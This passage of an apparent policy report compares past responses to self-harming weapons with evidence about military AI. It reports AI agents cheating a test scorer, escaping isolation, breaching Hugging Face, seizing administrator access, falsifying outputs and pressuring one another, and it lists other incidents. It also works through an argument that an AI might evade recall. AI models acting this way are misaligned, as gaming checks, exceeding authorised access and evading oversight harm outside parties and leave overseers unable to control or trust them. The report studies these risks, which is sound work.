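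President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, although they had never harmed American troops in battle. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The evidence for this came from field trials and medical reasoning, and in that respect biological weapons are a closer parallel to nuclear winter than gas is. They are also a closer parallel because the people who had to be convinced were senior officials rather than frontline soldiers.

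The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had described the danger a month earlier. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, its effects were hard to confine to the target, and some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected. Nobody had a good defence. The United States had no system for detecting a biological attack and no prospect of one.

However, this danger does not explain Nixon's decision very well. *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five microbes in the American stockpile, including those that cause anthrax and Q fever, and two toxins. None of the seven spreads easily from person to person, so the risk of an epidemic reaching America was smaller than Nixon's words suggested. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, which are poisons rather than living organisms and cannot cause an epidemic.

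Accidents that harmed the American side do not explain it either. In 1968 nerve agent from an army test in Utah apparently drifted off the range and killed about 6,000 sheep. In July 1969 a nerve agent leak on Okinawa sickened 23 American soldiers and a civilian. Such incidents caused controversy over American policy, but these two involved chemical weapons, which Nixon kept, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first.

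Low military need is a better explanation for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Biological agents take days to make people ill, which makes them nearly useless in a battle. After 25 years of work, the armed forces had eight aircraft spray tanks for spreading them and no missile warheads in service. The programme cost about $35 million a year, compared with $172 million for chemical weapons. Nixon also had nuclear weapons as a substitute. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying he would use them to answer a germ attack.

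Fear of proliferation was another reason to give up biological weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that even a country with little modern industry could inexpensively acquire a limited biological capability. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been urging officials not to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which were expensive, so it had little to gain from showing other countries how to make a cheap alternative.

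It is also doubtful that the armed forces changed their minds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons, but President Nixon overruled them. He could do so fairly easily because few commanders depended on these weapons.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which bans the development and possession of these weapons. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people in and around the city. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, the authorities responded to the leak by moving production to a more remote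 plant in Kazakhstan.

In this case, a biological weapon had killed Soviet citizens, and the officials in charge knew it, but they moved the danger elsewhere and kept the weapon. The contrast with the United States suggests that evidence of harm did not decide either country's policy. Secrecy probably made the Soviet choice easier, since neither the public nor foreign governments could hold anyone responsible. Suspicion may also have contributed, because some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

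### American cluster munitions since 1991

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. It suits large targets such as columns of vehicles. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing, and these duds can go off days or years later when someone picks them up or steps on them. In the Gulf War of 1991, American troops advanced quickly over ground that their own artillery and aircraft had just covered with bomblets.

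The General Accounting Office reported in 1993 that duds from American cluster munitions had killed at least 25 US military personnel. Seven were engineers who died while clearing an Iraqi airfield. Others had handled the bomblets without knowing what they were or because they wanted a souvenir. In 2002 the same office reported that these duds had killed or injured 80 Americans, about 6 percent of all American casualties in the war and almost as many as landmines had caused. The Defense Department knew of the harm to American troops soon after the war.

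The department also knew from its tests how often the bomblets failed to explode. The dud rate was about 16 percent for the army's main cluster rocket, the M26, and about 14 percent for common artillery shells. An M26 held 644 bomblets and a launcher held 12 rockets, so a full salvo of 7,728 bomblets would have left more than 1,200 duds on the ground.

The first department-wide policy on duds came ten years after the war. Three defence officials have set the rules since then.

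| Policy | New weapons | Existing weapons |
|---|---|---|
| William Cohen, January 2001 | At least 99 percent of bomblets must explode, for weapons entering full production from fiscal year 2005 | No limit |
| Robert Gates, June 2008 | No more than 1 percent duds | Senior regional commanders must approve use; no use after 2018 if more than 1 percent are duds |
| Patrick Shanahan, November 2017 | No more than 1 percent duds, or features that make duds less dangerous | Senior regional commanders must approve use; no deadline for retirement |

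Cohen's policy required engineers to fix the weapon but did not apply to existing stock. American and British forces scattered nearly two million bomblets in Iraq in 2003, most of them from unreliable older weapons. Afterwards some of the army's officers asked whether these shells were a relic of the Cold War, because fear of duds had made commanders reluctant to use them where their own troops would soon be.

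Gates went much further and would have retired most of the stockpile, but the deaths of 1991 were not the main reason. Three weeks before he issued his policy, 107 countries had agreed on the text of a treaty banning cluster munitions, mainly because duds kill civilians. The United States stayed out of the treaty but needed a policy it could defend to allies who were joining.

Shanahan removed the deadline a little over a year before it would have taken effect. The department had not bought enough replacements and feared a shortage in a war against a large army, for example in Korea. In its new policy, it called cluster munitions legitimate weapons with clear military utility. In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ones. The Pentagon said that at most 2.35 percent of their bomblets would be duds, far below the rates in its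 older tests but still above the limit Gates had set.

The weapon's role did shrink somewhat when the army developed a guided rocket that could replace the M26 for many uses. The rocket sprays tungsten fragments over an area and contains no bomblets, so it leaves no unexploded ones behind. Where the army had no such replacement, it kept the old weapons.

### Does learning about nuclear winter change minds?

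An experimenter can test how information about nuclear winter affects people's decisions in an imaginary war by giving it to only some of them and comparing their answers. Historians cannot show what officials would have decided if they had known more or less about nuclear winter.

For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) surveyed 3,000 people from an online panel, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. In each country, 750 people answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two graphics explaining it and estimating the resulting famine. The other 750 saw neither. Everyone then read a fictional news story in which Russia explodes three Hiroshima-sized weapons over mostly rural parts of Ukraine, and said whether they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

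Among Americans, support for the nuclear strike was 21.1 percent without the information and 17.5 percent with it. In Britain it was 20.9 and 18.0 percent. CSER's *Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ is too low given current risks*, a summary from Ingram's research centre at Cambridge, gives these differences as 16 and 13 percent. Those figures are relative to the original support, so they sound larger than a drop of three or four percentage points.

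Ingram describes the results as statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, but this is true only for the two countries combined. If the information had no effect, a difference as large as the combined one would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The figure is about 8 percent for the United States alone and 15 percent for Britain alone. ScienceAlert pointed out that the report was not peer reviewed.

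The American result also came entirely from Democrats, whose party held the presidency. Their support fell from 96 people to 66, while the number of other Americans who supported the strike rose from 62 to 65. This might mean that Democrats were more willing to believe climate scientists, but Ingram's study was not designed to test that. Ingram also asked how much the risk of killing foreign civilians or causing a global famine had influenced each person's answer. He did not publish the replies, which would have helped to show whether fear of famine changed people's minds.

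Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells ran two survey experiments in 2018. According to the War Prevention Initiative, Americans were less likely to support a nuclear strike when they were given vivid details of its effects or told explicitly that it risked retaliation.

People in real crises also hear counterarguments. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2025) gave Americans competing messages about the legality of nuclear use, its military effectiveness and the precedent it would set. (Scott Sagan is not the Sagan of TTAPS.) Most messages had modest effects that counterarguments could reverse. The most effective message warned that American use might make adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons later. In CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Valentino said that this message "stuck"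 even after people heard the case against it.

That warning is about harm to one's own country, which is some reason to think a message about ruined American harvests could last too. But Ingram did not include any rebuttals. In a real debate, a critic could cite the Los Alamos simulations in which most of the smoke stays low, which might shrink the effect.

Fear for one's own side can also increase support for nuclear use. In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected American troop deaths rose. A government considering a nuclear strike would probably tell its citizens about such deaths.

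Research on how people respond to nuclear weapons is still young. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 articles since the Cold War and described much of the work as scattered, one-off studies. Researchers need to replicate Ingram's finding before anyone relies on it.

### From public opinion to official decisions

Public opinion can affect decisions about nuclear strikes only if officials respond to it. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 103 members of the British parliament, 420 US government employees and 406 UK government employees. Each participant imagined advising the president or prime minister. Most read either that a large majority of the public supported a nuclear strike or that a large majority opposed one, while a third of the government employees read nothing about public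 opinion.

Public support considerably increased willingness to advise using nuclear weapons first in response to an Iranian chemical attack. The share likely to advise a nuclear strike rose from 34 to 57 percent among US employees, from 26 to 42 percent among UK employees, and from 19 to 35 percent among parliamentarians. Public support raised these shares by only 9 to 11 points when the strike would answer a North Korean nuclear attack, and much of the evidence for these smaller increases was too weak to rule out chance.

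Ingram's scenario was also about retaliation. In the North Korean case, the imaginary poll swung from 83 percent against a nuclear strike to 83 percent in favour, a rise in support of about 66 points. If the effect on officials were proportional, a 3-point drop in public support would reduce the share of officials advising a nuclear strike by about half a point. This crude estimate shows how little of Ingram's effect might reach a president through public opinion.

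Information might influence officials directly instead. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) found that American military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the public to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons were closer to the officers' view. Knowledge may have made them more reluctant, but people who dislike nuclear weapons may also read more about them. The findings suggest that a short briefing would change fewer minds among officers than among the public, because fewer officers favour nuclear use to begin with.

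An officer who becomes less willing to approve a nuclear strike may still leave the war plan unchanged. Survey experiments measure whether someone would approve a strike, but planners choose the targets years earlier. Readers of Weinberger's 1985 report spent far more than a minute reading about nuclear winter, yet American planners continued to count only blast damage.

### When armies fix a weapon and when they drop it

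When gas and cluster munitions caused casualties among their own troops, armies made the weapons safer, because they still wanted what the weapons could do and saw a way to fix them. This took about two years for gas, during a war. It took much longer for cluster munitions, and the old stock remained in service because replacing it was expensive. No army gave up either weapon because of these casualties alone.

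Giving up a weapon was easier when another could serve the same purpose. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and its biological arsenal was small and cheap. The country gave up chemical weapons in similar circumstances. By the early 1990s its conventional weapons had become much more accurate and the Soviet threat had faded. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023.

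Three kinds of weapon are too few to establish a general rule, and most of the evidence comes from two countries. But the Soviet programme shows that proof of harm does not always lead a state to give up a weapon, since the Soviet Union kept making anthrax even after an accident killed dozens of its citizens.

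## What evidence is there that military AI could harm the side that uses it?

Armies could count their own casualties from the gas and bomblets they used. Automated weapons have also killed people on their own side, but the best-documented cases are more than 20 years old. The evidence about newer AI comes mostly from civilian companies testing their own models, and the worst predictions rest on argument because nothing like them has happened yet.

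### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them as friendly or hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

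On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

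The inquiry found that several things had gone wrong at once. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio challenge, had failed without warning the aircrew. The battery did not have the codes for a second, simpler check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

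The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory factor. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without full links to its headquarters, not that the computer launched the missile by itself.

On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to his aircraft carrier (date and name from The Register, 2004). The Patriot's computer had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the system's operators for the US Army. Paul Scharre reports in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was in automatic mode and fired without an order once the launchers were ready. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

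American Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one flight in 20,000. That rate describes the risk to a pilot, but the 18 percent matters more to a crew deciding whether to believe the computer. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. If the computer had misclassified one flight in 1,000, it would have raised about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

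Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault and trainers did not teach crews about it. Over 25 years the crew's job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising a computer that operated it. The Army still trained crews with routine drills and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. After the war it kept the Patriot and worked on new software and training, much as the British army kept using gas after Loos and improved its delivery.

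These cases are strong evidence that an automated weapon can kill people on its own side, but weaker evidence about AI escaping control. People decided to fire on the Tornado. Nobody ordered the shot at the F/A-18, but the computer was in a mode that allowed it to fire by itself, and it was applying the rules its programmers had given it.

### Failures of newer weapons

Crewless boats have had accidents too. In August 2025 Reuters reported two in US Navy tests. In one, off California, a boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a crewless boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

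By December 2026 nobody had publicly documented a case in which an AI weapon in service with armed forces acted outside its orders and its operators could not promptly stop it. This is only moderately reassuring, because armed forces often keep accidents secret, and the full version of the Defense Science Board's Patriot report is classified. Countries at war have even less reason to publicise their weapons' failures.

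### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The clearest example of AI agents escaping control involves a civilian company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

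Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (TechCentral.ie) puts the board's traffic at about 70,000 messages and files. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and roughly 5 percent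 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Most already had correct answers, obtained by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject them. The attack did nothing to improve their scores.

Most of the known damage fell on outsiders. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that they also got into four accounts on four other online services. At OpenAI, the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, an internal service went down, and some training had to be delayed, but the incident did not affect the company's products or its customers' data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant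 loss of control’*, stresses that the agents "came back" and took over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. This takeover is the part of the incident that most resembles a weapon harming its owner.

This was a loss of control in the sense that would matter to a commander. The agents rebuilt their message board by 8 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face's staff and software had stopped the activity on its servers. OpenAI could still end the tests and deactivate the research model, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

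In late May, an OpenAI team had seen the agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. The Patriot's testers had also found the fault before the accidents. In both cases, the people who needed the knowledge did not get it.

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main events, but the investigators did not check everything OpenAI reported. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include assessing OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. They took no payment from the company but relied on the transcripts it gave them. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that before joining the investigation she had wrongly expected a few separate escapes or a single group of related agents. Cotra is a specialist in AI risk,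 so a military planner could easily be just as wrong.

OpenAI's test conditions were unusual for a civilian product but would be less unusual in a military cyber unit. Such a unit would also want a model that neither refused to attack nor gave up on hard targets. The comparison with a physical weapon is weaker, because a drone has limited fuel and ammunition and cannot break into a distant computer without a connection to it.

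### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, another American AI developer, disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes the breaches to a misconfigured test environment that gave the models internet access, and lists several similar incidents. The Hindustan Times article reports another, which OpenAI disclosed in November.

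| When | System | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May | A Google Gemini model | Breached three companies after a misconfigured test environment gave it internet access |
| June | An OpenAI research agent | Accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics |
| July | An Anthropic model | Sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide |
| Autumn | An OpenAI agent | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them |

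None of these incidents seriously harmed the developer, and they differ in how much the model contributed. People had misconfigured the environments in the Claude and Gemini tests, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got past controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the email scripts resulted from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, which would mean that an attempt to make the model safer had made it less predictable.

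Repeated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give a better idea of how often such things happen than a list of incidents does. According to a September 2026 report in The Next Web, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent. The institute ran the tests in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

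In the same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a planned product is costly, which suggests that OpenAI took the results seriously, but outsiders cannot tell from the decision how often the model exceeded that scope or how much harm it could have done.

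Researchers at Texas A&M University used an offline environment to try to reproduce 108 reported accidents involving AI agents. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, a Japanese news summary, says they built two versions of each accident, one with the suspected cause and one without it. A program then checked the final state of the files and data, so the result did not depend on the agent's own report. The researchers reproduced the original harm in 96 cases, though some required older models or an adjusted setup.

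In the 62 cases that involved no attacker, agents missed ordinary traps, such as a test that shared a database with the live system or a payment in the wrong unit. Most of the harm still occurred when the instructions repeated a rule such as "do not change this". A military supply system could make the same mistakes with fuel or ammunition, harming its own side even if it controlled no weapons.

### Would a capable weapon turn on its operator?

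Some researchers fear that a military AI could resist being recalled, which they consider worse than making mistakes. They argue that a system that plans ahead to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is, will usually achieve more of it by running without interruption. An operator who can recall the system is therefore an obstacle. A system capable enough to recognise this may try to evade recall, unless its designers have made it give obedience at least as much weight as the goal.

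A simple example shows why it is difficult to use penalties to make military AI obey orders. Suppose a drone's software earns one point for each enemy radar it destroys, and would destroy ten on average if it ignored a recall order but only six if it obeyed. It will obey only if the expected penalty for disobedience is more than four points. If its operators catch disobedience nine times in ten, a penalty of five points is enough. If it can hide what it did, so that they catch it only one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than 40 points.

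Real AI models do not calculate this neatly, but armed forces have particular reasons to worry about the argument. They want weapons that are hard to find or disable and that keep working when an enemy jams the radio. Those qualities would make it harder for the owner to stop a weapon that did not follow orders.

A widely repeated story about a drone killing its operator in a simulation is false. Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a London conference in 2023 that the drone had done this because the operator was preventing it from hitting its target. He later said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The Air Force had not run such a simulation.

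The Hugging Face incident is better evidence and supports part of the argument. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the ones investigators saw were easy to notice.

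The agents compromised OpenAI's systems because they were trying to pass a test. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also got in each other's way and wasted days on answers they already had. The incident shows that a system can take over its developer's computers without being hostile, but not that a more capable system would resist being switched off.

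In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) doubted that autonomous weapons would soon cause a global catastrophe, because of their cost and the limits on how many could be produced. They defined such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They wrote three years before the Hugging Face attack, so they could not consider what its agents did, but better software does not by itself build more drones. They saw much more danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

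In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also worries about nuclear weapons. Most of the dangers he describes do not require AI to disobey anyone. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide and offer them a narrow list of options. Leaders under stress also tend to trust machines, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. The Patriot crews had already shown how this can happen. Kimball expects more independent systems to add to the risk of catastrophe.

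An enemy might also deceive an AI weapon. OpenAI found that its agents did not always distrust goals they received from other agents. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. An enemy who could send messages to a group of military agents might be able to give them orders in the same way. The owner would then lose control of the agents even though they were not trying to escape.

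For the weapons that armed forces use today, errors and deception are more likely dangers than a deliberate revolt, because they require only abilities and weaknesses that AI systems already have. In cyber operations, the sceptics' case is weaker than it was before July 2026, because agents have now spent days attacking a company that nobody told them to attack. Having a person approve every action would help against agents like these, but it would help much less against the kind of error that destroyed the Tornado. People approved that shot after about a minute's thought, having been taught for years to trust the computer.

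### How the evidence compares with that for nuclear winter

Researchers can observe an entire AI failure, from the instruction to the damage, and repeat it without the suspected cause. They cannot test the theory of nuclear winter this way, because that would mean burning a hundred cities. For small accidents, the evidence that AI can harm people its users did not intend to harm is therefore better than any evidence on the climatic effects of nuclear war.

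The catastrophic scenarios for nuclear winter and military AI both depend on extrapolation, but the extrapolation for nuclear winter has a firmer basis. The physics that relates smoke to lost sunlight is the same for one burning city as for a hundred, so most of the dispute is about how much soot there would be and how high it would rise. Researchers have no comparable law for inferring from an AI agent that cheats on a test whether an AI weapon would attack the army using it. More capable systems might resist control more effectively, or developers might learn to train them better.

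Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about nuclear winter, because soot will absorb sunlight in the same way even if countries replace their warheads. An AI developer may correct a fault within weeks or release a new model that behaves worse, and the UK institute's two results differed by a factor of almost five.

This evidence is also harder for outsiders to check than the nuclear winter calculations. Any group with a climate model could repeat those calculations, and groups in several countries did, some hoping to prove the original authors wrong. But only OpenAI had the complete records of what its agents did in July.

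## How have governments and armed forces responded to signs that AI can escape control?

Six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of unreliable AI. The statement is in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the defence department.

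In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended. Hegseth did not define the word, and the surrounding sentences are about learning and adopting new tools quickly, so he may have partly meant agreement among the department's offices. Either way, he was telling officials to use AI before they had settled all their doubts.

Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026, and most of its orders are about speed. The department must be using the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Contracts must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot forbid legal uses. One of seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to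 carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

This strategy gives AI a larger role, so it fits none of the four outcomes (redesign, restriction, a smaller role or giving the weapon up). Weinberger left American nuclear policy unchanged in 1985, saying the science was too uncertain. Hegseth was more candid in conceding that there was a risk and accepting it. But he published no estimate of the risk, and weaker testing would make it harder to estimate, whereas the Patriot's testers had at least found the fault in its computer.

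### The rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. The last published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

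These rules restrict how armed forces use a weapon and shape its design. They are probably at least partly a response to accidents. Paul Scharre, who later wrote about the Patriot shootdowns in *Army of None*, led the group that drafted the 2012 version. But the directive exempts some systems from the senior review, including those that defend a base or ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, so senior officials might never review a system like the one that killed Lieutenant White.

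Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review, but imposed no major new limits. The directive still does not define "appropriate levels" of human judgment. American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

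Some weapons can do more by themselves than their users allow. One example in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission alone. The chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike. The reason for this restriction could be the law, technical weakness or caution, so it is only weak evidence that officers fear losing control.

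In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but sets no time limit for that action. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company before OpenAI corrected them.

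Trump also ordered agencies to write standard methods for testing AI and to prioritize research on controlling it. On paper this is a redesign, although he told them in the same memorandum to adopt AI faster. Another provision bars any company from being able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander would not want a supplier to switch off his software during a battle. But in July the developer was the one that could deactivate the model, so the armed forces would need a reliable way to deactivate such systems themselves.

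The 90 days ran out by the end of September, but the department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December.

Officials have promised that people will stay in charge. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to the same report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Joint Staff had revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, and includes a warning that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but the promise may not last long.

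### American military decisions since July

The January strategy, the April doctrine and the June memorandum all came before the Hugging Face attack, so none can be a response to it. Decisions after July are better evidence of whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

One of them does restrict AI. On 31 August the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved new rules for software that AI helps to write. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any change it makes to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help investigators after an accident. The rules are sensible, but they address faulty code more than systems that act beyond their orders, and there is no public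 sign that the attack prompted them.

The largest decision since July expands the role of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a plan to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer in a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders issued a timetable on 30 November. They intend to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready to begin work by 1 October. The Army issued its own orders the day after Hegseth's announcement. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance among the equipment the Army wants in service by fiscal year 2028.

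The Senate's draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would create a similar command, with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. A command that tests its own weapons can learn quickly, but it also has a motive to overlook faults that would delay them. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the act by 216 to 212 in July, while the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November. Both bills will expire unless Congress passes a final version by 3 January.

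Congress was more cautious in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee to study future AI and how to govern it, including systems that could match or surpass people at most mental work. The study could lead to restrictions later, but it does not impose any.

At least one American defence body has stopped work on an AI system after it did not work as intended. Reuters reported that after the accidents with crewless boats in 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The harm was obvious and fell only on the United States, and the unit could act without waiting for anyone else. But it paused only one supplier's contract, and the Navy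 went on developing crewless boats. Owen West, who later directed the unit, now runs Project Agincourt.

In a better-known pause, the US Space Force temporarily barred its staff in September 2023 from using web-based AI tools such as chatbots for government work. It did so because it was worried about the security of its data, not because anyone had lost control of an AI system.

None of the decisions since July that are described here stopped or delayed an AI weapon because of what OpenAI's agents did. Armed forces may have stopped or delayed some in secret, especially in cyber units, where the agents' behaviour would be most relevant.

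AI companies held back more visibly in 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Those were commercial decisions, not officers' judgements about military value, but they may still affect what the armed forces receive. Hegseth's 30-day deadline starts when a company releases a model to the public, so it doesn't apply to unreleased models.

### Brakes and guardrails

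The White House was reluctant to slow AI down. On 26 September Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Three days later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers how the companies manage themselves and sets no rules for military use of their models. It might still lead them to build models that are easier to control, which the armed forces would then buy. Hegseth announced Project Agincourt the following day.

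By 20 November Trump sounded more worried. He told reporters that "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, "may be too super", and that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

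### The talks with China

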